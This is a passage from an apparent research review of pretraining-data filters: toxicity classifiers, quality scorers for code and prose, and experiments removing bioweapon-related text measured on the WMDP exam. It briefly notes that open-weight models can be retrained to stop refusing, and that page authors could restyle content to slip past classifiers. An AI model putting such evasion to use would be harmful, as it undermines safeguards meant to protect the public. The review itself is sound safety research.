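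Self-inflicted harm shows the opposite pattern. HarmFormer closely reproduces TTP's labels in this category, but those labels have a precision of only 59 percent, the lowest of the five categories. The precision estimate is itself uncertain because TTP-Eval has just 12 toxic pages of this type. TTP found 10 of them, which is compatible with a true recall of about 55 to 95 percent.

TTP's scores may also somewhat overstate how well it works, because its designers revised the prompt to improve its performance on TTP-Eval. They tuned it for GPT-4 Omni, and recall fell to 55 percent with Gemini 2 Flash, 23 percent with Gemma 2 27B and 3 percent with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. A developer who uses a published rubric with a different labelling model therefore has to test the labels again.

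Mendu and colleagues also tested HarmFormer on OpenAI's public moderation set, which has its own labels for 1,680 short texts, 522 of them toxic. HarmFormer had an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.66 for Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, and 0.70 for the best of three versions of Llama Guard 3, a moderation model. But its precision was 0.64, down from 0.88 against TTP's labels. Some of the drop may be because the texts are much shorter than the web pages HarmFormer was trained on.

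HateBERT, an existing model for detecting hate speech, transferred poorly to a broader set of harms, even though that is a much smaller step than going from Python to prose. As released, it found 29 percent of the toxic pages in HarmFormer's test set. After fine-tuning on TTP's labels, it found 78 percent, and its F1 score rose from 0.39 to 0.81. Two other models, fine-tuned on the same labels with the same input length, scored 0.82 and 0.83, so the recipe worked with all three models and the choice of starting model made very little difference.

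### What the corpora contain

Mendu and colleagues also ran TTP on a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The table gives the percentage of pages with each label. A page can count towards several types of harm, so the rows don't add up to the totals.

| Label | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Toxic: ideological harm | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
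| Toxic: sexual content | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Any toxic content | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Any topical content | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.6 |

FineWeb is a cleaned selection from Common Crawl, but by this measure its share of toxic pages is almost as large as the raw crawl's. Sexual content is much rarer in FineWeb, while each of the other four types is more common. If the 3.9 percent of FineWeb's pages counted as toxic are of average length, they contain nearly 600 billion of its 15 trillion tokens.

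The share of topical pages is also three times as high in FineWeb as in the raw crawl. Mendu and colleagues point out that quality filters discard many shopping pages, which leaves a larger proportion of news, health and law. Discarding those pages would also raise the share of any toxic pages that the filters don't recognise. This is further evidence that filtering for quality doesn't by itself make data safe, though it concerns general cleaning and not the educational classifier behind FineWeb-Edu.

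These percentages depend on TTP's accuracy on ordinary pages, which is hard to infer from TTP-Eval, where up to a third of the pages are toxic. If TTP wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless pages, those errors would account for nearly half of C4's reported toxic share and about a quarter of FineWeb's. Toxic pages that TTP missed would make the true percentages higher.

Even the comparison between corpora is not fully reliable. TTP tends to misclassify reporting on harmful content as promotion of it, and FineWeb has proportionally more news than the raw crawl, so some of FineWeb's apparent toxicity could be journalism. Having people relabel a few hundred flagged pages from each corpus would resolve much of this uncertainty.

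In the same paper, Mendu and colleagues gave six existing language models the openings of 10,376 passages from the audited pages and had TTP label the completed passages. On average, TTP labeled 26.7 percent of them toxic, and 76 percent when the opening was already toxic. The label is broad. In one example, a model continued a passage about microwave manufacturers by writing that they had no interest in studying harm to food and health, and TTP labeled this toxic. None of the six models had a counterpart trained on filtered text, so the test doesn't measure how much HarmFormer would have helped. Mendu and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

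### A second look at flagged documents

Measuring a filter's precision in use requires judging again the documents it flagged in a real corpus. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this for the released SafeLM classifier in an appendix to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They were looking for harmful documents in the Dolma 3 mix, a large open corpus, so that they could insert short comments about values into them. Scoring their source pool of about 1.15 trillion tokens took about 579 GPU-hours, which is little for a corpus of that size.

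The classifier gave 77.4 percent of the documents a score of 0, 9.7 percent a 1, 8.2 percent a 2, 2.7 percent a 3, 1.0 percent a 4 and 1.0 percent a 5. Minder and colleagues treated the 4.7 percent of documents that scored 3 or higher as harmful. They then had Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable model, rescore samples of these documents.

Of 975 documents that the classifier had scored 5 (severe), the highest score, Opus confirmed 26, or 2.7 percent. It gave 61 percent a score of 0 or 1, meaning they were essentially harmless. Typical false alarms were domain ownership records, pages full of piracy keywords or search-engine spam, safety data sheets and source code.

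Some of these mistakes are easy to understand, such as those on safety data sheets, which list the ways a chemical can poison or burn people in order to prevent it. The SafeLM classifier's training texts probably included few programs, so its scores on source code may mean very little. A classifier trained mostly on prose failed on code, which is the reverse of the problem with running phi-1's code classifier on web pages. Exempting code from the filter would avoid the false alarms but would also let malware through, so a developer with a mixed corpus would do better to build a separate classifier for code.

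Lower scores were unreliable too. Opus gave a lower score to 85 percent of the documents that the classifier had scored 3, and to 98 percent of those it had scored 4. It rarely found the opposite error, identifying only 3 severe documents in a sample of 1,000 that the classifier had scored 3 or 4. A document downgraded from 4 to 3 would still count as harmful, so these percentages don't directly give the classifier's precision at the threshold. But if the samples are representative, Opus's scores imply that at least about 62 percent of the documents treated as harmful should not have been, counting only the downgraded 3s and the harmless 5s.

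These figures illustrate the base-rate problem with a classifier in actual use. In a million documents like these, about 10,000 would score 5, of which some 270 would be severe. Another 37,000 would score 3 or 4, of which about 110 would be severe. That makes roughly 380 severe documents, not counting any that score below 3. The classifier wrongly gives a 5 to just under 1 percent of non-severe documents, an error rate that would look excellent on a balanced test set. But non-severe documents outnumber severe ones by more than 2,600 to one, so about 97 percent of the documents that score 5 aren't severe.

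The base rate may not be the whole explanation. Maini and colleagues deliberately accepted lower precision for higher recall, and Opus may have a higher threshold for calling something severe than GPT-4o-mini, their labelling model. Opus is also not a human expert, and some of the 97 percent could be cases where people would agree with the classifier, though this is unlikely for many of the domain records.

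The audit also can't measure recall, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, because both samples came from documents with scores of 3 or more. If even 1 in 10,000 of the documents below that threshold were severe, they would add about 95 severe documents per million, or a fifth of the new total. Measuring recall would require relabeling a large random sample of low-scoring documents, since a sample of 1,000 would most likely contain no severe ones.

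Low precision did little harm to the paper's main purpose, since a harmless document flagged by mistake only received an unnecessary comment. But Minder and colleagues also trained a comparison model that did not learn from any document with a score of 3 or more. That filter excluded 27.6 billion of 500 billion tokens, or 5.5 percent, and much of the excluded text was harmless. If such a model turns out no safer than an unfiltered one, the result may reflect the quality of this classifier as much as the value of filtering.

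### What developers disclose

There is less evidence from the companies that train the most capable models. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), by Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and colleagues, reviews how these companies guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and cyberattacks. It lists pretraining data filtering as one of five current safeguards. Two of the five change the model itself: filtering and post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The other three are monitoring, access control and evaluations before release.

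*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists data filtering among the common ways to keep a model from acquiring harmful abilities, with a caveat about how effective these methods are. The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) reports that all member firms have outlined measures against misuse.

A developer's outline of a filter does not show whether the filter works. To judge that, an outsider would need to know what the developer tried to remove, how much text it removed, how many of the removed documents were harmless, whether it replaced them, and how it measured success. A multiple-choice biology exam is much easier to run than a test in which a model helps with a realistic laboratory task, and a filter could succeed on one and fail on the other.

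OpenAI published much of this information for an image generator in 2022. Its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. Staff wrote a specification for each category, collected a few hundred positive and negative examples, and trained a classifier. They then improved it in rounds by having people label the images it was most likely to get wrong. To reduce false alarms, they had people label images that the classifier had flagged. To find misses, they looked for harmful images that it tended to overlook and had people label the pictures most similar to them.

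OpenAI set the threshold to favour recall, reasoning that it is much easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5 percent of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate the company's policy. To test the effect, OpenAI trained one version of GLIDE, an earlier image model, on the full data and another on the filtered data. The second version generally produced less graphic and explicit material.

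The filtered model also produced fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, while the filtered model produced almost only men. OpenAI suspected that images of women in the original data may have been sexualised more often, so that even an accurate filter would remove more of them, and that the classifier may also have been biased. The company counted words in the captions before and after filtering and found that "woman" had become 14 percent less frequent and "man" only 6 percent.

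To correct this, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image x came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and gave each remaining image a weight in training:

weight(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

An image with a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The classifier had to be fairly crude, because an accurate one might have learned the filter's own rule. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1 percent of their original values. OpenAI later loosened the filters themselves. According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this enlarged the training dataset and reduced the bias against generating women.

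The word count is a useful precedent for text filters because it takes little compute and requires no trained model. A developer could count the names of ethnic groups, dialect words or branches of medicine before and after filtering. The loss of informal English from FineWeb-Edu suggests that developers would often find losses this way. Reweighting is less certain to help with text. It can give the remaining pages on a subject more weight, but it can't restore a fact that appeared only on the pages the filter removed.

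Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens and curated web pages, code and scientific documents separately, partly to preserve valuable material in mathematics, science and programming. This suggests that a developer working at this scale does not expect one filter to suit every kind of text.

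In its main safety result, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. Both figures describe the finished model, after safety training, so they can't be credited to the choice of pretraining data. The distinction matters more for an open-weight model than for one that a company hosts and monitors, because people who download the model can retrain it to stop refusing.

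Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a little evidence about the limits of any filtering of their pretraining data. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is more permissive and available to vetted users. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. If the pretraining data was filtered, the filtering did not keep the model below that level. It may still have lowered the model's abilities, but only a comparison with an unfiltered version would show by how much.

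A system card can give little space to training data. In one that Anthropic published in July 2026, the sections on training data, crowd workers and the usage policy all begin on page 10, so the section on training data takes up less than a page. That is hardly enough room for a rubric, error rates and the results of a controlled comparison.

Anthropic discloses more about the classifiers that monitor Fable 5.1 in use. It reports that they block some harmless requests, that it chose a wide safety margin because the model's cyber abilities had increased, and that false alarms were still rarer than with Fable 5 at launch. Users notice when these classifiers block a reasonable request, and the company can adjust them without retraining the model. A pretraining filter's mistakes are harder to notice and correct, because users don't see which harmless pages it removed and the model needs more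 training to learn their contents.

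## Training experiments with quality filters for code and web text

Most published experiments that train language models on filtered text test quality filters. They measure a filter's effect on the model and also help show what a quality classifier selects. A classifier made for code is more likely to be useful elsewhere if it detects something that all good documents share than if it mostly responds to comments, layout or a familiar style.

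### Filters for source code

*Seed-Coder* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a family of 8-billion-parameter code models. The developers first removed duplicates and files with syntax errors, which cut their raw GitHub data by about 98 percent. They then had DeepSeek-V2-Chat give 222,066 files an overall score from 0 to 10, based on readability, modularity, clarity and reusability, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter regression model to predict the scores. They used it to remove roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of the files, leaving about a trillion tokens in 89 programming languages. The phi-1 filter, by comparison, discarded more than four fifths of its code.

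One of their examples shows why they wanted a large model's judgment. A Python function that turns temperatures into descriptions has a tidy layout and a helpful comment, but it prints "Freezing" only if the temperature is both below 0 and above 1. Simple rules about comments and formatting would let it through. A large model might detect the contradiction, but a small model trained to imitate the large model's scores could match most of those scores using only comments and layout.

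The ByteDance team reports better benchmark scores during pretraining when language models filtered the data than when minimal rules did. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) compared scoring by language models with a stronger baseline. They continued training Llama-3.1-8B on about 50 billion tokens, 16 percent of them code, and changed only the code between runs. Removing Python files that didn't compile cut the collection by about 10 percent. They then removed another 34 percent with a linter, a program that checks code against fixed rules of good practice. This step raised the HumanEval score by a little more than one point.

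Next, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored every remaining snippet from 0 to 10 on ten criteria taken from Google's Python style guide, and snippets scoring below 6 were dropped. This improved on the linter by less than one point, and a point on HumanEval is fewer than two problems. A small classifier trained on the same labels would probably not have done better than the large model. However, Llama-3.1-8B had already learned from a lot of code, which may have left less for a filter to improve than in the phi-1 experiment, where the models were trained from scratch.

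Rewriting the code helped much more than scoring it. Fujii and colleagues had the same 70-billion-parameter model first tidy the style of each snippet, which added 7 to 9 points, and then make it self-contained and more efficient, which added another 5 or 6. This took only 22 percent more computation than scoring. Some of the gain probably comes from the rewriting model's programming skill, so the result is evidence that data can be improved, but not that scores identify the best data.

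A code scorer may not work equally well across programming languages. InternLM2's developers trained code scorers for this older family of open models on roughly 50,000 labelled samples and found that agreement with human judgment varied by language. More training data didn't help much. They used the scorer only for languages where it matched people's judgments on a test set. They also found that rules about code style misclassified too many good files. Stack-Edu, a code dataset that Fujii and colleagues used for comparison, was filtered with a separate classifier for each of 15 languages.

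### A trusted set against the crawl

Nait Saada and colleagues give the most detailed analysis of what a filter for web text selects. They studied the older, reference-based kind of classifier, which is trained on equal numbers of documents from a small trusted set and an ordinary web crawl. It scores each document by the estimated probability that the document came from the trusted set.

The experiments used RedPajama-V2, a crawl of 32 trillion tokens, and several trusted sets, including OpenOrca (questions with model-written answers), KnowledgePile (knowledge-rich web documents) and the ARC-Easy exam questions themselves. For each trusted set, models with 350 million parameters were trained on smaller and smaller filtered fractions of the crawl. Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filter became stricter, but dipped at the strictest setting when the trusted set was a collection of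 mathematical pages.

As the filter tightened, the models first got better at predicting text from the trusted set and then got worse, for every trusted set except ARC-Easy. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. This is evidence against the natural explanation that the filtered crawl increasingly resembles the trusted set, since the models should then have kept getting better at predicting its text.

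The paradox comes from what the classifier estimates. An ideal classifier would give document x the score

score(x) = p_trusted(x) / (p_trusted(x) + p_crawl(x))

where each p is the probability of drawing such a document from that source. Suppose a page of type A makes up 2 in a million documents in the trusted set and 1 in a million in the crawl. It scores 2/3. A page of type B makes up 10 in a million in both, so it scores 1/2. Type B is five times as common in the trusted set, yet a strict filter removes it first, because it is just as common in the crawl. The filtered corpus therefore lacks much of what is ordinary in the trusted set, and a model trained on it predicts that part badly.

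Nait Saada and colleagues call this implicit filtering of the trusted set. They tested the idea by dividing KnowledgePile into tenths by score. As the filter on the crawl became stricter, models kept improving on the highest-scoring tenth but became sharply worse on the lowest. Averaged over all ten parts, performance improved and then declined, as in the original result. This is good evidence for the first half of the explanation.

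The second half of their explanation is that the high-scoring part of the trusted set is also the part that helps with benchmarks. To check this, they fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top tenth of KnowledgePile and, separately, on the same number of tokens from the whole set. Only the top tenth improved its ARC-Easy score. They also tried a method that matches the crawl to the trusted set. With OpenOrca as the target, models trained this way predicted OpenOrca better than those trained with the classifier but had lower exam scores. With ARC-Easy itself as the target, matching gave higher exam scores than the classifier. These results fit their explanation, though most of the evidence comes from small models and one school science exam.

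The paper claims that classifier-filtered text can be better for training than the trusted set itself, even when the trusted set is large enough to train on. No curated collection was big enough to test this, so the researchers used OpenOrca to select the best 20 percent of the crawl and treated that as the new trusted set. They then trained a second classifier on it and kept the top 1 percent of the crawl. A model trained on the 20 percent scored 50.1, and one trained on the 1 percent scored 53.8. Both training sets are filtered web text, so the comparison mainly shows that a second, much stricter filter beat a looser one, not that filtered web pages beat a curated library of the same size.

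They also proposed a test of whether a score measures quality in a deeper sense. Call one dataset clean and another dirty. The clean one is "better data-conditioned" if a model trained on it predicts the dirty text at least as well as a model trained on the dirty text:

loss(trained on clean, tested on dirty) ≤ loss(trained on dirty, tested on dirty)

Training on cleaner text can improve a model's predictions of dirtier text because training is imperfect and noise slows it down. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* tested this by shuffling the words in some documents, and training on cleaner versions mostly did improve predictions of dirtier ones. The pattern disappeared when the paper ranked documents by the classifier's score instead, so a low score doesn't behave like a high level of noise. It could simply mean a different subject or style, which a model learns best by training on more of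 it.

A developer can't build a safety filter just by collecting wholesome text and keeping the pages that resemble it. That filter would remove whatever is more typical of the web crawl than of the collection, including harmless chat and shopping pages.

### Style, format and subject

Classifiers trained on rubric labels don't depend on a trusted set, but they also respond to style. In the experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised the scores that FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave them. The effect was even larger for two classifiers that Nvidia had trained on labels from other large models. Their average scores rose from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59. At the usual threshold of 3, one Nvidia classifier rejected the original but accepted the rewritten version for over 7 percent of the pages, and the other did so for 5 percent. FineWeb-Edu's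 classifier did so for a percentage between these two, and even at a threshold of 4 it accepted about 1 percent of the rewritten pages.

All three classifiers are built on the same embedding model, so they may share a weakness that another embedding model would not have. Changing the labelling model didn't remove the effect, however, and it appeared in all 26 subject areas examined. Scores also varied by subject. Science pages were among the highest with or without rewriting, so a fixed threshold selects some subjects far more often than others.

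Some of the increase is justified. Penedo and colleagues' rubric gives points for coherent organisation and an easy-to-follow style, and a page that presents the same facts more clearly may well be better for teaching. Rewriting probably also removes advertisements, which the rubric counts against a page. But whoever writes a web page controls its style, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz point out that people with an agenda could reformat their pages to get them past a filter. A safety classifier that relied on style to detect harmful pages would have the same weakness.

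The ByteDance team used a separate scorer to filter web pages about programming for Seed-Coder. It gave high scores to online shops and documentation sites, which have standardised layouts, and lower scores to forums, although many forums contained valuable discussions. The team had to correct for this bias.

### Moving a scorer to another kind of text

No published experiment seems to have applied a code-trained classifier to prose and measured how well it worked, either by comparing its scores with human labels or by training a model on the text it selected. Claims that a code classifier would itself work as a safety filter for prose therefore have no direct evidence.

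*QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) informally examined the opposite direction, from prose to code. It trained a model to rate documents for writing style, facts and trivia, educational value and required expertise, then looked at sample ratings of GitHub files. The model rated code with comments and documentation higher for writing style and facts. For required expertise, it rated a web page's style sheet lowest and code for an embedded system highest. The extract at the 95th percentile for educational value was prose about code, an explanation in Spanish of how to handle text in Ruby. These ratings look sensible, but they come from a handful of extracts with no error rate, and the model's training data included 10,000 pairs of GitHub documents.

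*Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) tested how well a quality classifier transfers from one human language to another. On Portuguese pages labelled by GPT-4o, FineWeb-Edu's English classifier had an F1 score of 0.48, against 0.77 for a classifier trained on Portuguese. The same team trained another classifier the same way, with new labels for toxic and offensive content, and it had an F1 score of 0.78.

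A quality classifier can, however, work on a language it wasn't trained on. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to rank French pages. Its ranking correlated at 0.88 with that of a classifier trained on French, where 1 means identical order. They also trained one-billion-parameter models on the French text each classifier selected, and the Nordic classifier's selection gave a higher average score.

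The choice of embedding model probably explains much of the difference from the Portuguese result. Turki and colleagues used one trained on about a hundred languages, which gives a French sentence and its Swedish translation similar embeddings, so a classifier can work on French text without having seen any French. A code scorer would similarly need an embedding model that places good code and good prose close together, and it isn't obvious what that would mean.

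Turki and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether the signal that carried over is meaning or formatting, since the classifiers learned from reference collections that include exam questions and chat-style instructions in many languages. One result may point to formatting. A classifier trained on Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian and Catalan agreed less with the French classifier (0.71) than the Nordic one did, even though its languages are much closer to French. Turki and colleagues suspect interference from similar grammar. But this classifier also used a larger, different reference collection, while the Nordic and French classifiers used the same one, so the collection may matter more than the language.

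Developers of recent models generally don't rely on such transfer. *IMU-1* (2026) describes a small model whose developers scored web pages with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and Python files with Stack-Edu's. The thresholds started at 2.75 for web pages and 3.75 for code, and both were raised later in training. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) reports using separate classifiers for text and mathematics, and checking code with parsing and some test runs. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a step in the open Marin project that sorts documents into five quality bands, with separate thresholds for code, prose and mathematics.

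The method of training a small classifier on a large model's scores is easy to reuse. *MegaMath* (2025), which describes a mathematics corpus, used a large model to score 25,000 code samples on two rubrics, mathematical content and educational value. A model with half a billion parameters was then trained to identify files that scored at least 4 on both.

### Several scores for each document

If quality were a single property, different ways of asking about it would give much the same ranking. Wettig and colleagues tested this with their four criteria. Instead of having GPT-3.5 grade one text at a time, they had it compare 250,000 pairs, because its comparisons agreed better with their own judgment. They then trained a model to assign each text a rating s, such that the probability of preferring text B to text A is

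P(B preferred to A) = σ(s_B − s_A)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal ratings give 50 percent, and a difference of 2 gives about 88 percent. The comparisons under the four criteria were not strongly correlated, and the criteria also differed in how useful they were for training.

*DataMan* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 14 criteria, derived by having GPT-4 examine documents that a language model predicted unusually well or poorly. The criterion whose name comes closest to safety is "sensitivity". The table gives average scores on the same ten benchmarks for models of 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens unless stated otherwise.

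| How the training text was selected | Experiment | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Wettig and colleagues | 44.9 |
| At random, 45 billion tokens | Wettig and colleagues | 46.8 |
| Writing style | Wettig and colleagues | 45.0 |
| Educational value | Wettig and colleagues | 46.7 |
| Professionalism | Peng and colleagues | 46.9 |
| Sensitivity | Peng and colleagues | 48.3 |
| Style consistency | Peng and colleagues | 48.7 |
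| Highest overall score | Peng and colleagues | 49.1 |

Selecting for educational value helped about as much as training on 50 percent more random text, while selecting for beautiful writing gained almost nothing. The sensitivity result may not show that a safety-related filter can improve general ability, because each of the 13 criteria in Peng and colleagues' experiment raised the average by 2.0 to 3.8 points, which suggests a common cause. Most documents in their corpus scored 4 or 5 on most criteria, so choosing the top scorers often excluded little. Their method also balanced subject areas, which the random baseline did not. Their baseline averages match those of Wettig and colleagues to the decimal, so they may have reused the earlier models instead of training new ones on their own corpus. Comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen text with the same balance of subjects would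 show how much the sensitivity ratings contributed. Peng and colleagues also didn't test whether the sensitivity-filtered model behaved more safely.

In *Meta-rater*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for the best way to combine 25 scores. They trained 256 tiny models on data selected with random weightings of the scores, fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from the weights, and chose the weights with the lowest predicted loss. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting data averaged 47.0 percent, compared with 43.8 for random text and 46.2 for the best single criterion. Selecting by a plain average of all 25 scores gave 44.7. Educational value received the largest weight, 5.64 percent, while writing style received 0.05 percent.

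Most correlations between the scores from trained classifiers were below 0.6, so the classifiers measure partly different things even when they are all meant to measure quality. None of the scores that Zhuang and colleagues describe measures safety. Adding a safety score would not necessarily make the selection safer, because the method gives weight to whatever lowers the loss on a validation set. If hazardous chemistry papers lowered that loss, the formula would favour them. A developer would have to apply a safety threshold separately.

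In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) use small models to label each document for 18 properties, including educational value, reasoning, commercial bias and a five-level rating of content safety. They checked 10,000 documents from each quality tier of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus and found heavy marketing and thin content even in the "high" tier. They have not yet tested whether selecting text by these labels produces better models. When they created the safety labels, content filters on some commercial models blocked objectionable documents, and people had to label a small number by hand.

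None of these four projects reports a correlation between quality and safety. Longpre and colleagues found earlier that toxic documents tended to have higher quality scores, partly because of books. Even a small correlation could mislead a developer who worries about rare, severe harm. If 400 documents in a million are dangerous and all of them rank in the top tenth for quality, the correlation between being dangerous and being in the top tenth is only about 0.06. But a filter that keeps the top tenth would retain all 400 among 100,000 documents, making dangerous text ten times as common. If danger and quality were unrelated, about 40 would remain and their share would not change, so the same number of training tokens, filtered from a larger crawl, would contain about as many dangerous documents as without the filter.

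The share of dangerous documents that pass each quality threshold is the more useful figure. Idahl and colleagues have released labels for more than three billion documents, so anyone could estimate this share without training a model. They caution that their safety labels are no substitute for a dedicated moderation system, so people would still need to check samples of both the documents labelled unsafe and those labelled safe.

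## Training experiments that remove documents with dangerous knowledge

A filter for dangerous knowledge has to keep a model from learning about one subject without making it worse at others. In August 2025, two groups published experiments that tested this by training models with and without the text their filters flagged. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about weapons of mass destruction, and O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford removed text about the biology behind bioweapons.

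In both experiments, the filtered models scored lower than unfiltered models on questions related to weapons and about the same on most other tests. How much knowledge they lost is less clear, because both experiments relied on the same multiple-choice exam, and a model can answer much of it correctly by guessing well.

### The WMDP exam and its shortcuts

The exam is called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) because its questions cover harmless knowledge close to weapons work. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions on topics such as virology, reverse genetics and the history of bioterrorism. One question asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist would also need to know. Random guessing scores 25 percent because each question has four options.

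O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option would score 46 percent on the multiple-choice biology test. Three language models that saw only the options, without the questions, still chose correctly 50 to 55 percent of the time. A model can therefore score far above the 25 percent expected from random guessing without knowing the biology, and filtering the training data can't remove that skill.

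They made two repaired versions of the exam. For one, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. The other is a cloze test, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The software calculates how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question:

score(a) = (1/n) × Σ log p(aₜ | question, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

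Here a is an answer of n tokens, and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by n keeps long answers from scoring lower just because of their length. This version has 1,076 questions and leaves out the other 197, which make sense only when the options are visible, for example when one option is "Both A and C".

O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 53 percent on the full exam, 43 percent on the 868 questions and 36 percent on the cloze test, so much of its apparent knowledge depended on the format of the test.

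The 405 discarded questions still tested some knowledge of biology. On them, the unfiltered model scored 73 percent and a model trained on filtered text scored 49 percent, a gap of 24 points. On the remaining 868 questions, the gap between the same two models was under 9 points. If the discarded questions had tested only the ability to spot a likely-looking option, removing biology papers would hardly have changed the scores on them. Familiarity with a field probably helps a model guess, so the effects of shortcuts and knowledge can't be cleanly separated.

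### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues compared six classification methods. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 score, 0.96, compared with 0.94 for a much smaller fine-tuned classifier. The synthetic test documents were answers to WMDP and MMLU questions, and Chen and colleagues later tested the trained language models on questions from the same two benchmarks. The classifier test should therefore have been an unusually good predictor of the final result.

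Chen and colleagues trained models on text filtered in three ways: with the small classifier alone, with the small classifier plus a list of hazardous names, and with the small classifier followed by the prompted Claude model. Adding the names brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents that contained them. When the prompted model was also used, the language model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on WMDP than the one trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues attribute this to unrealistic test documents and an inadequate prompt.

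If the prompted model cleared nearly every document that the small classifier had flagged, as their explanation suggests, the dangerous text would have stayed in the corpus and the score would not have changed. This doesn't explain why the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one. The most likely cause of that increase is chance variation between training runs.

They chose the small classifier alone. With this filter, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Chen and colleagues call this a reduction of 33 percent, because they measure from the 25 percent that guessing would earn:

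(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above 25 percent, which is about what a model that knew nothing would score by guessing. The filtered model scored 2.9 points lower, losing one third of that advantage.

The same arithmetic also shows that there was little knowledge to remove. A model that knows some of the answers and guesses the rest at random would need to know about 12 percent of them to score 33.7 percent, and about 8 percent to score 30.8 percent. Always choosing the longest option would have beaten both models on the biology questions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the filter removed some relevant text, but it can't show how the filter would affect a model that knows the subject well.

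The size of the reduction is also uncertain. Each accuracy has a margin of ±0.4 points. If that is a standard error, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 22 to 44 percent of the advantage. Chen and colleagues also chose the threshold after plotting the results for several, which tends to make the result look better than it is.

Chen and colleagues tested the filter's effect on natural science (the chemistry and biology questions in MMLU), MMLU as a whole, mathematics, code and prose. None of these harmless abilities dropped significantly at the chosen threshold. Across all thresholds, filtering caused no apparent harm to four of them, and the mathematics results were too noisy to show a pattern. Natural science is the most informative test because an overly strict weapons filter damages it first. But the results are reported only relative to the unfiltered model. If that model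 scored as close to chance in college chemistry as it did on WMDP, a real loss would be hard to detect.

The scores for code and prose use a different scale, based on perplexity:

score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without filtering)

A model would score 0.99 if its perplexity rose by 1 percent and 0.67 if it rose by a third. The filtered model also scored 0.67 on WMDP, but that result amounts to about three more wrong answers in every hundred, whereas a rise of a third in perplexity would be serious damage. Comparing a score near 1 for prose with 0.67 for weapons therefore somewhat exaggerates how selective the filter was.

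Chen and colleagues describe their model only as medium-sized and don't say what share of the corpus they removed. They checked samples of the flagged documents and found that these matched the content they were targeting, but they don't report how many matched, so readers can't calculate the filter's precision.

### The design of *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues disclosed far more, and released their models. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from DCLM, a web corpus already filtered for quality. The last 50 billion, used for the annealing stage, combined fresh web pages with scientific papers, Wikipedia and question-answering exercises. They included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would know a lot of biology, which would make a harder test for the filter.

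In the table, "both stages" means the full cascade, the blocklist followed by the fine-tuned ModernBERT classifier, and "blocklist" means removing every document the list flagged. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | WMDP-Bio, 868 questions | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
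| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Blocklist | Both stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |
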